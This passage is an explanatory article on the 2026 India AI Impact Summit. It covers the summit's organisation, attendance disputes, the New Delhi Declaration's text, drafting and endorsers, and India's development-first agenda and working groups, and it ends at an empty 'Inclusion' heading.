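# The 2026 India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

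## What the summit was and how it was organised

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Indian government hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. A diplomatic conference and a large public exhibition ran side by side. The conference produced the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding statement that the United States, China, Russia and the European Union endorsed. The summit was the fourth in a series and the first held in the Global South, a term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

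Britain began the series in November 2023 with a meeting at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. In Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to cooperate through their new AI safety institutes, and 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, France broadened the agenda to include the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. By New Delhi, the main subject had become the adoption of AI and its results for development, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the one after it in 2028.

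### Basic concepts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models were the subject of the summit at Bletchley Park, where governments worried about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes very large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Today's frontier models are all foundation models, but some foundation models are fairly small, cheap to run and much less capable.

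Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. People often count it in GPUs, the processors most common in AI work. Countries have very unequal amounts of it. The United States and China together account for about 85 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, NBC News, 2026).

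Diffusion is the spread of AI use through an economy and society, as distinct from the building of new models. In India, for example, the voice chatbot Kisan e-Mitra gives farmers access to a government payment scheme in 11 regional languages. It handles more than 20,000 queries a day, according to *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a paper from the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office. A country can have a lot of diffusion without its own frontier developer, but it needs a supplier of models and compute, and if that supplier is foreign, the government may fear losing access. This is why there is interest in sovereign AI, a country's ability to use and control AI without depending on a foreign supplier's consent, though speakers in New Delhi used the phrase in different senses.

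### Organisers and themes

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) ran the summit with the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that funds compute, data, models and skills. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and the ministry's senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, spoke for the organisers during the week. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the ministry gave policy direction and coordinated with other ministries and the state governments, the Mission shaped the core themes, and Software Technology Parks of India, a public body that supports technology firms, looked after the exhibition. Preparations included eight regional conferences across India between October 2025 and January 2026, and the organisers received more than 700 proposals for the main summit.

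The official motto was "Welfare for All, Happiness of All". Under it the organisers placed three themes, which they called sutras, a Sanskrit word for guiding principles or threads:

- **People:** AI that safeguards rights, widens access to services and spreads its benefits fairly.
- **Planet:** energy-efficient AI systems, responsible use of resources, and applications that help with climate action.
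- **Progress:** innovation, training and the use of AI to raise productivity and growth.

These are broad enough that almost any AI project fits under at least one. They are separate from the seven sutras in India's 2025 AI governance guidelines, which are principles for domestic policy.

Seven working groups, called chakras, did the detailed work. According to the Press Information Bureau, more than 100 countries engaged with them in some way.

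| Chakra | Subject |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Skills and changes in employment |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that serves diverse and disadvantaged communities |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | AI in research, and fairer access to research capacity |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Energy and resource use |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable access to compute, data and other basic resources |
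| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Uses that raise productivity and meet social needs |

Only Safe and Trusted AI directly addressed the main concern of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. The other six dealt mostly with who can use AI, who can build it, and at what cost.

### The week in New Delhi

The main venue was Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in the capital, with further sessions in two other buildings. The exhibition, the India AI Impact Expo, filled ten arenas and more than 70,000 square metres. The Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026) lists thirteen country pavilions, including a joint African one and those of France, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom, but none for the United States or China.

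Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the exhibition on Monday 16 February, the first day of panels and keynote speeches. Tuesday's programme included the release of casebooks on AI in health, energy, education, agriculture, gender empowerment and accessibility. The research symposium was on Wednesday 18 February, with the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad as academic partner. Its planned programme combined plenary sessions, international research presentations and a showcase of work from the Global South. Industry sessions ran the same day.

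The leaders met on Thursday 19 February. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February*, a notice from the prime minister's office, listed an opening ceremony at about 9.40 a.m., with French President Emmanuel Macron and United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres among the speakers, followed by a tour of the country pavilions. From noon, heads of state, ministers and senior figures from international bodies would set out their priorities on governance, infrastructure and cooperation at the Leaders' Plenary. The last item was a roundtable from 5.30 p.m., where chief executives and government leaders would discuss investment, research, supply chains and the deployment of AI.

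IndiaAI's *Agenda* scheduled the adoption of the declaration for Friday, along with a council meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of countries that cooperate on responsible AI. The conference ended that day, but the exhibition ran for an extra day, Saturday 21 February, which is why some accounts describe a five-day summit and others a six-day one.

The public exhibition and the leaders' meetings shared a building, which caused problems from the start. Exhibitors said that staff threw them out without warning around midday on Monday, ahead of a visit by Modi, and the gates stayed shut until about 6 p.m. (Nolan, *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*, Fortune, 2026). Several delegates told Reuters that unclear instructions had left people scrambling to retrieve their belongings, according to DW. Vaishnaw apologised on Tuesday, but that day also brought long queues, repeated security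 checks and sessions that ended abruptly (*Vaishnaw apologises, but chaos spills over to Day 2 of AI Summit*, ThePrint, 2026).

Police closed roads for official convoys, stranding many speakers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had to address an event about the report by video link. Inside the hall, staff of an Indian university caused embarrassment by presenting a Chinese-made robot dog as their own creation.

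On Wednesday Krishnan announced that on Thursday the venue would admit only invited dignitaries, official delegates and accredited media. Panda (2026), in *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19*, quotes him as saying that the leaders' meetings needed "a secured environment". To partly compensate, the organisers kept the exhibition open until 8 p.m. and added a day on Saturday.

### Attendance and character

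Published attendance figures differ by a factor of two. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by summit participants from the American think tank Brookings, gives 300,000. Singh and colleagues give about 600,000, as does Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026), also published by Brookings.

The lower figure may come from registrations, which had passed 300,000 when the government announced the extra day, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21*. The higher one matches the government's closing count. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a post on the website of NeGD, a government digital agency, reports about 600,000 people attending in person and more than 900,000 online views. A day before the exhibition closed, Vaishnaw had put the number of visitors at more than 500,000, according to News On AIR's *India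 AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026).

The gap may exist because the organisers added up daily entries. Panda reports nearly 250,000 visitors on the Tuesday alone, and a student who came on three days would count three times. The number of separate people could then be much nearer to the registrations. Even that lower figure is far larger than attendance at the earlier summits, which Alanoca and Okolo put at 100 participants for Bletchley Park and just over 1,000 for Paris.

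The number of countries represented is also uncertain, though less so. Nolan reports delegates from over 80 countries. India's foreign ministry put the number at 100, as News On AIR (2026), the public broadcaster's news service, reported on 20 February, and Singh and colleagues report delegations from more than 100. The Statesman's *‘First AI summit in Global South,’ says Vaishnaw* gives the highest figure, 118. Some of these counts may cover official delegations and others participants of any kind.

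Singh and colleagues count 22 heads of state or government at the summit, while the foreign ministry counts 20. French President Emmanuel Macron and Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva attended. Neither the United States nor China sent its head of state. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. The summit coincided with the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday, and with the start of Ramadan. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates withdrew at short notice.

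The organisers deliberately opened the summit to the public. Krishnan told the Brookings participants that they wanted to democratise it and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Attendees who spoke to Jett and Perlo saw a trade-off, with far more people able to take part than at earlier summits but fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy. Brookings judged the result "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The summit's finances lend some support to that judgement. The government told parliament that it had spent 650 million rupees (roughly $7 million) on the summit and earned 690 million from exhibition space and related services, according to Deccan Herald's *AI Impact Summit generated Rs 69 cr in revenue* (2026).

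### Where the parties divide

The widest disagreement is over what governments should deal with first. Singh and colleagues argue that bringing AI to people who lack it is a legitimate basis for global cooperation in its own right, and need not wait until governments have settled the questions of safety. Those who worry most about catastrophic risk fear that governments will spend their few joint meetings on adoption while the most advanced AI develops without their involvement.

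A second dispute is over who should make the rules for AI and whose technology other countries should rely on. In his speech, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright and offered American chips, cloud services and models as a path to "strategic autonomy". Critics replied that India should build its own foundation models to avoid depending too much on the United States. India also appealed to the middle powers, the countries other than the United States and China that have enough influence to shape AI policy together. It is less clear whether these countries want the same things from each other or from the United Nations.

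The summit was widely open, but who had influence there is disputed. Alanoca and Okolo complain that civil society organisations had no place in the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. India's defenders can point to the crowds and to working groups that included far more countries than had attended the first summit.

The remaining disputes are about whether the summit's pledges and plans will produce results, and there is some evidence on this from the months since February. Thirteen companies made voluntary pledges on usage data and on testing in more languages, and governments planned shared tools for judging whether AI systems are trustworthy. It is unclear how much either can achieve without enforcement. It is also unclear whether shared compute, data and models will reduce India's dependence on foreign suppliers, as India hopes. Companies also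 announced more than $200 billion of investment, much of it for data centres. There are questions about how much of the money is new, how much of it they will spend, and whether India has the electricity and water to run what they build.

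## What the New Delhi Declaration says and who endorsed it

The New Delhi Declaration, formally the AI Impact Summit Declaration, has a preamble, a passage on each of the summit's seven themes and a conclusion. It has fewer than 1,000 words, excluding the list of endorsers. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, issued a separate New Delhi Declaration in September 2026.

### The text, part by part

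The preamble, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), begins with the summit's motto and states the belief that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity." The endorsers describe the arrival of AI as a turning point. They want more cooperation between countries and a "multistakeholder" approach, which gives companies, researchers and civil society a voice alongside governments. They also promise to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty. This is the only place in the declaration where they say they "will" do something, and a government could keep the promise just by attending the next meeting.

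The first two themes are about access and adoption. Under "Democratizing AI Resources", the endorsers agree that countries need digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity to make full use of AI, and that AI resources should be cheaper and easier to get. They do not define those resources or settle who should pay for them. Under "Economic Growth and Social Good", they agree that wide adoption of AI could drive development, and that open-source applications, whose code anyone can use and change, can help "where appropriate". Neither passage contains a target, a date or a sum of money.

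"Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the subject of the earlier summits. The endorsers agree that people will trust AI only if it is secure, trustworthy and robust, and that "potential security aspects" need more study. The means they list are voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks" that leave room for innovation and serve the public interest. Governments that want strict AI laws and governments that want none can both accept the word "appropriate". No endorser commits to testing models before release or telling other governments about accidents.

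The next three passages are less contentious. On science, the endorsers agree that better access to research infrastructure would help scientists in more countries use AI. On social empowerment, they agree that AI can bring people knowledge and services, and that collaboration would speed its adoption. On human capital, they list kinds of training people will need, from AI literacy for the general public to courses for officials. They do not mention job losses, although their interest in retraining suggests governments expect some.

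"Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency" is the only passage that mentions a downside of AI, which is its growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. The endorsers "underscore the importance" of energy-efficient systems, but they set no limit on consumption and do not ask companies to publish their energy or water use.

In the conclusion, the endorsers "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" and look forward to turning these into "concrete actions", which they do not name. The declaration uses the word "committed" only here.

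### What "take note" and "recognize" mean

Most of the passages end by mentioning something the working groups produced, such as a charter, a platform or a playbook. The verb before each one shows how strongly the endorsers were willing to support it.

| Theme | Initiative | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | take note of |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons | take note of |
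| Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | recognize |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | take note of |
| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | take note of |
| Human Capital | Guiding principles for reskilling; playbook on workforce development | take note of |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI | recognize |
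| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Playbook on resilient AI infrastructure | take note of |

In diplomacy, "taking note of" a document is a neutral acknowledgement that it exists. A government that does so has neither approved the document nor agreed to follow it. This matters most for the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Singh and colleagues count only 25 countries and organisations that endorsed the charter, so most of the governments that took note of it in the declaration did not endorse it.

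"Recognize" is somewhat more supportive, since it implies that a thing has some standing. The endorsers recognise only the "development" of the Trusted AI Commons, a planned shared repository of tools for testing AI systems, which means little more than that work is under way. They go further on the principles for efficient AI, recognising that these "would guide us" towards resilient and efficient systems. This is the closest the declaration comes to accepting a standard of conduct, though the standard's title includes the word "Voluntary".

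The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration and "non-binding" three times. Every initiative in the table has one or both labels except the two playbooks, and the endorsers describe one of those as "a reference resource". A single sentence in the conclusion would have made the whole text non-binding, but the drafters labeled almost every item, apparently so that no one could later quote a passage on its own as an obligation.

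### Legal weight

The declaration has no legal force. Endorsing it is a public statement of political support, and parliaments do not ratify it. The list at the end is headed "Endorsing countries/international organizations", though news reports often say that countries "signed" the declaration. It sets up no body to check what governments do afterwards.

EU officials classified the declaration as non-binding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted the member states' approval before it endorsed the text in the EU's name. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), a file that officials opened on 12 February, describes this step as "Approval of a non-binding instrument". The Council, where the member governments meet, proposed to give its approval by written procedure, in which governments reply in writing without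 debating the matter in a meeting. This suggests that they did not expect the declaration to change anyone's obligations.

A government that ignores the declaration therefore risks only slight embarrassment, because the endorsers promised so few specific actions. Critics can show that a country has broken a specific promise, such as one to test models or cut energy use, but it is much harder to show that a country has not acted on a statement that it looks forward to cooperation.

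### What the text leaves out

The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "frontier" or "human rights". "Safety" had appeared in the statements from all three earlier summits. The declaration also omits "governance", "regulation", "transparency", "ethical", "inclusive" and even "Global South".

Several summaries credit the declaration with more than it contains. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the declaration's ambitions a bigger role for AI in health care and education, along with "ethical safeguards and transparency". The text has nothing on health care, ethics or transparency, and it mentions education only as a way to give people AI skills. *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026), a summary by MLex, a news service for lawyers and regulators, reports that countries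 agreed to make AI "safe and trustworthy", but the text contains "trustworthy" and not "safe". Singh and colleagues write that the declaration centres on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance". The declaration is voluntary, but it does not cover ethics.

*Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP that ran in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, describes the declaration as cautious about safety risks and gives misinformation, surveillance and AI-designed germs as examples. None of these appear in the declaration. AFP seems to have added them to explain what "potential security aspects" might mean, but a reader could easily mistake them for the declaration's own examples.

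Some of the confusion may come from the Indian government. According to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), the official press release stated that participants reaffirmed their commitment to shared global priorities "in AI governance". The phrase in the declaration itself is only "shared priorities". The addition is small, but the American delegation rejected global governance of AI that same week.

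### How governments drafted it

The talks were under way by mid-January. *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), a Council of the European Union document dated 15 January, notified member states that the Commission planned to help prepare "a statement or declaration" for New Delhi. A telecommunications working party was to consider it a week later.

By 10 February the wording was essentially final. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which officials sent to the same working party that day, contains the whole declaration, with a blank for the number of countries and the letters A, B and C in place of their names. Later changes only corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", and added a comma. A note that the Council circulated on 13 February still has the 10 February text, including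 the errors.

This is hard to reconcile with The Hans India's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted*, which reports that the leaders' sessions on 18 and 19 February finalised the declaration. The leaders may have formally approved it then, but they did not change its substance. Any bargaining had ended more than a week before most of them arrived.

The subject of the bargaining is harder to establish. Officials labelled the draft of 10 February "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but it does not appear to be public. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", while the heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues also report that the group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI systems. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose. The words "safe" and "safety"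 therefore seem to have been in the material that went into the talks and to have been removed by 10 February. It is not known which government wanted them out, or whether India removed them itself to avoid an argument.

### Why publication slipped to Saturday

On Friday 20 February, the day planned for the declaration's adoption, Vaishnaw announced that it would come out on Saturday. He said governments largely agreed on the text and India was "just trying to maximise the number" of endorsers, according to *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP report on a South African broadcaster's website. More than 70 countries had endorsed it by then, and he hoped to pass 80. He would not describe the contents. The only line of the declaration available to Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, came from an EU press release.

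The drafts support Vaishnaw's account of the delay, even though delays at the end of a summit usually suggest a fight over wording. The text that appeared on Saturday was the one European officials had been reading since 10 February, though some governments may still have been asking for changes and failing to get them. Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by US, 79 other countries* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw comparing the total with the roughly 60 signatories in Paris, and reports him as saying that many foreign ministers were still discussing the declaration with the Indian government.

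By midday on Saturday, government sources were telling the Indian news agency ANI that the declaration had 80 endorsers. The text was still unpublished that afternoon, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. It came out late in the day with 88 names. The extra day therefore added at least eight endorsers and perhaps as many as 17, and India evidently cared a good deal about the number.

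### How many endorsed it

Published totals for the declaration's endorsers range from 81 to 94. Most of the differences arise because the counts were made on different dates and only some include two organisations as well as countries. The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency that finances farming projects in poor areas.

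| Date in 2026 | Total | Countries | Organisations | Countries added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 88 | 86 | 2 | |
| By 23 February | 89 | 87 | 2 | Bangladesh |
| By 24 February | 91 | 89 | 2 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| Later | 92 | 90 | 2 | Colombia |

Vaishnaw himself gave the first of these totals, according to Metro Vaartha's *86 nations, two int'l organisations sign AI Impact Summit declaration*. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, gives 89 two days later. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) also lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica, Guatemala or Colombia. On 24 February the government announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined since publication, according to *91 countries and global organisations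 join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026). The foreign ministry's list of 92 adds only Colombia, so Colombia must have joined last. It had probably done so by 12 March, when Brookings wrote that the United States had joined 91 other countries and organisations.

The remaining figures are errors or partial counts. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which is the total of 91 with IFAD left out. The Pioneer's headline gives 81, but the article gives 88. A table in Singh and colleagues lists "92 countries, the EU, and the IFAD", which would make 94 endorsers. The ministry's list numbers the EU 91 and IFAD 92, so the correct figure is 90 countries and two organisations.

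The New Delhi declaration still had by far the widest support in the summit series. Singh and colleagues count 28 countries and the EU supporting the Bletchley Park declaration, and 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission supporting the Paris statement.

### Who is on the list

All the members of the G7 endorsed the declaration, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to join the Paris statement a year earlier. China and Russia endorsed it too. Russia had not joined the Bletchley Declaration, and Russia, China, Brazil and India itself had not joined the one in Seoul.

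The countries that endorsed the declaration include several enemies and rivals. Russia and Ukraine endorsed it while at war with each other. Israel and Iran both endorsed it. So did the United States, which went to war with Iran soon after the summit; an editorial in Dawn on 6 June described that war as three months old. China, a strategic rival of India, also endorsed the declaration, though it sent only a small presence to New Delhi.

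The EU and all 27 of its member states endorsed the declaration, making up 28 of the 92 names. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed it: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. This is a weak showing for a summit that India built around the needs of developing countries. The African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris statement, is also missing.

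### Who is missing

The most prominent countries that did not endorse the declaration are South Africa, Nigeria, Pakistan, Türkiye, Argentina and Vietnam. Malaysia and Thailand did not endorse it either. South Africa, Türkiye and Argentina are the only G20 countries missing from the list. South Africa is also the only early member of BRICS missing, as Brazil, Russia, India and China all endorsed the text.

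None of these governments seems to have explained its absence in public. A country may have objected to the text, seen no benefit in endorsing it, sent no delegation, or had a foreign ministry that was slow to respond. Four countries joined after publication, so a missing name in February did not always mean a refusal. China endorsed the declaration despite having similar grounds to Pakistan for staying away, so rivalry with India may not be enough to explain Pakistan's absence.

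Some countries probably attended the summit without endorsing the declaration. The highest attendance count, which The Pioneer also reports, is 118 countries. If that count is right, at least 28 of them did not endorse the declaration. Some of the lower counts are close to the number of endorsers.

### What the breadth of support shows

The Indian government treats the list of endorsers as proof of agreement, and its official release described the declaration as "a broad-based global consensus on leveraging AI for economic growth and social good". Singh and colleagues add that India balanced very different national approaches to AI, and that a country from the Global South has now shown it can set the terms of a major conversation about technology. Sharma is more reserved, finding the seven themes broad and generic and accepting that getting many governments to agree usually dilutes the language.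 He still thinks it a great sign that governments so hostile to each other endorsed one document, and he values its references to open-source AI and the multistakeholder approach.

Others think the declaration drew so many endorsements because it asked little of its signatories. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thinks the American endorsement shows that the industry approves of the agenda and that it does not meaningfully protect the public.

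The EU and the United States both endorsed the declaration, although they disagree about global AI governance. On 20 February, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as reaffirming its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The same day, Kratsios rejected any such governance in a speech for the United States. Both could endorse the declaration without giving up their positions because it does not contain the word "governance".

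The Paris statement called for AI to be "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and for more coordination in global AI governance. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, the Financial Times quoted an unnamed official as saying that such language had put the United States off. The New Delhi declaration kept "secure" and "trustworthy" but dropped "ethical", "safe" and "governance", and the United States endorsed it. That decision had wider reasons related to the American approach to AI as a whole, but the wording had clearly become easier to accept.

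Britain's endorsement is harder to explain this way. Britain had complained that the Paris statement was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security, but the New Delhi text has only a few lines on security and nothing on governance. Either the lines on security were enough, or the British government saw less reason to decline once the United States had endorsed the text.

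The endorsements are still informative. Two close allies of the host refused to endorse the Paris statement, which was also non-binding, so governments evidently read such texts carefully and will withhold their names over a phrase. By accepting that AI should be more affordable, that its spread can help development and that its energy demand is a problem, 90 governments at least agreed on what is worth discussing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, took roughly this view, telling AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all.

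The declaration's endorsers agreed on a list of subjects and that spreading AI is desirable, but this falls well short of consensus on what to do. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British foreign affairs think tank, told Perrigo that full agreement on how to govern AI was "a far cry from reality", and nothing in the declaration contradicts her. On questions that divide the endorsers, such as whether there should be binding rules and who should write them, the drafters either used wording that no one needed to oppose or left the matter out.

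## India's case for putting development first, and the seven working groups

The Indian government wanted the summit to focus on how countries use AI, because most of them will never build a frontier model. They urgently need to decide which tools to buy, whom to train, and how to reach people whose languages AI developers have neglected. The seven working groups were meant to turn this view into practical help.

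### The argument

India's case starts with what people in poorer countries lack now. A farmer who cannot read might benefit from a voice service in his own language, even one that runs on an older model, but he gains nothing from a chatbot that works only in written English, however capable it is. India has about 490 million informal workers, who mostly lack contracts and social protection, and the Press Information Bureau presents AI as a way to widen their access to services. One of its examples is BHASHINI, a government language platform whose more than 350 AI models cover at least 36 languages in text and 22 in speech.

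Officials also point to India's record with earlier technology. The *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025) from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, cites Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and UPI, which lets people pay each other instantly by phone. India took fingerprint scanning and mobile payments, which were invented elsewhere, made them cheap, and brought them to hundreds of millions of people. The government hopes to do the same with AI.

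This leads to India's complaint about the earlier summits. Most governments have little to contribute to a meeting that covers only the dangers of models from a few laboratories, because they have no such laboratory to regulate and few specialists who could test a model. Lele and Pradhan (2026), writing for an Indian defence think tank, note that most of Africa and the Asia-Pacific do not adhere to earlier global principles on AI. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental body of developing countries, makes a similar complaint, arguing that the many high-level meetings on AI have helped push those countries' priorities aside.

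Rules can also do harm if only the leading countries shape them. Singh and colleagues want governments to keep AI governance from entrenching the existing concentration of technology. For example, a testing requirement that costs millions of dollars per model could put a start-up in Nairobi out of business but would be a minor expense for a large American company.

The most persuasive part of the case connects development to safety. In July 2026 India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva that the Global South must close its "glaring capacity gaps" before it can participate meaningfully, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). A health ministry that cannot test a diagnostic tool has to take the supplier's word that it is safe. This suggests that skills, data and compute are partly safety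 measures, and that a summit that helps countries acquire them serves both development and safety.

All this is a good reason to put development on the agenda, but it does not justify dropping risk from it. A country that imports a frontier model also gets its faults, often with less capacity to deal with them. Indian ministers do not openly dispute this. In the same speech, Singh called for human oversight of AI and steps to prevent its misuse.

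In a concept paper for the summit, IndiaAI promised to shift the focus from "high-level political statements to demonstrable impact". A month before the opening, the AI Now Institute (2026) warned that the official themes could "appear unfocused", though it accepted that India had a hard task in such a divided world. The declaration is itself a high-level political statement, so whether India kept its promise depends largely on what the working groups produced.

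### How the groups worked

India chaired every group alongside partner countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. This let a few other governments help lead the work while India kept influence over every text. Several of the Indian chairs were senior officials, including Abhay Karandikar, who led the science group and runs the national Department of Science and Technology, and Pankaj Agarwal, who led the group on resilience and efficiency and is the top civil servant at the power ministry.

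India invited the remaining governments through diplomatic channels, sometimes at short notice. *Cumbre sobre el impacto de la IA en la India 2026* (Embassy of India, Lima, 2025), posted on Saturday 15 November, is an invitation to the inclusion group's first meeting, a 90-minute video call at 6.30 a.m. Peruvian time that Monday. Officials in Peru may have heard about the meeting earlier by another route. Still, the official figure of more than 100 countries that engaged with the groups may include some that did little more than join a call.

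In January the groups met in Indian cities, with some participants online. The human capital group met in Guwahati, Assam, on 5 and 6 January, according to the Press Information Bureau. The schedule put the science group in Mumbai on 8 January and the economic growth group in Lucknow on 12 January. The inclusion group met in Hyderabad, probably on 16 January, the date given in Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Hyderabad*. NeGD also lists a meeting in Bengaluru on 20 January. It was probably the resilience group's, since IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* lists that city, with tentative dates of 16 to 20 January.

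The declaration was nearly final by 10 February, just 25 days after the Hyderabad meeting, so the drafters had to mention some of the groups' products before they were ready. This may be why the endorsers took note only of "the development of" a platform for social empowerment.

Governments could endorse each of the groups' texts separately, so one reluctant government could not block the others. A country could join the science network, for example, without accepting the principles on reskilling.

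| Group | Co-chairs | Main output | Endorsers or partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | India (T. G. Sitharam) with partner countries | Guiding principles for reskilling | 23 countries |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | India (Rajesh Aggarwal), Switzerland, Nigeria | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | 20 countries and UNICEF |
| Safe and Trusted AI | India with partner countries | Trusted AI Commons | 22 countries |
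| Science | India (Abhay Karandikar), Canada, Singapore | Network of AI for Science Institutions | 19 countries |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | India (Pankaj Agarwal), France | Guiding principles on efficient AI | More than 20 countries |
| Democratizing AI Resources | India with partner countries | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 25 countries and organisations |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | India (Debjani Ghosh), Netherlands, Indonesia | Global AI Impact Commons | More than 80 entries from over 30 countries |

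The charter had 22 endorsers in an earlier count, fewer than Singh and colleagues report, so a few seem to have joined late. The other figures date from soon after the summit, and some may also have risen since.

Only about a quarter as many countries joined any one programme as endorsed the declaration. The smaller number is probably the better guide to how many governments intend to act. Nigeria helped to lead the inclusion group but did not endorse the declaration, so a country missing from the declaration may still have an interest in the work.

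### Skills and jobs

The human capital group addressed a fear shared by rich and poor countries that AI will take people's jobs. At the Paris summit in 2025, Modi said that technology does not make work disappear, "only its nature changes", and that governments should therefore invest in training. *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on World of Work*, a presentation by the V. V. Giri National Labour Institute, a research body under India's labour ministry, opens with this remark. It also lists job displacement among AI's effects, along with a possible gain of $438 billion in India's GDP by 2030.

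Past industrial revolutions support Modi on the total number of jobs, but the people who lost the old jobs were often not the ones who got the new ones, and some communities took decades to recover. Even if he is right about the long run, much depends on who gets training and help in the meantime.

The group's main text is a set of voluntary principles for reskilling. The organisers also released the Equitable AI Transitions Playbook with the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency where governments, employers and trade unions negotiate labour standards. South Centre describes the playbook as a people-centred approach to supporting workers and communities as AI changes the economy. The declaration also mentions a "playbook on AI workforce development". South Centre lists no product with that title in its review of what the summit produced, so the two playbooks may be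 the same document.

The International Labour Organization's links with unions and employers should make the playbook more useful than one from a technology ministry alone. But its principles are easiest to apply where people have formal jobs, with an employer who can release them for a course and perhaps pay for it. A street vendor or day labourer has no such employer. Under one programme, the Indian government supports 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI, according to the Press Information Bureau. These 13,500 people could help India build an AI industry, but the country's 490 million informal workers need something different, such as basic digital skills and services simple enough to use without training.

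The principles are voluntary, so a government can endorse them without training anyone. The group's success will depend on whether finance ministries pay for training, and those ministries were not the summit's main audience.

### Inclusion

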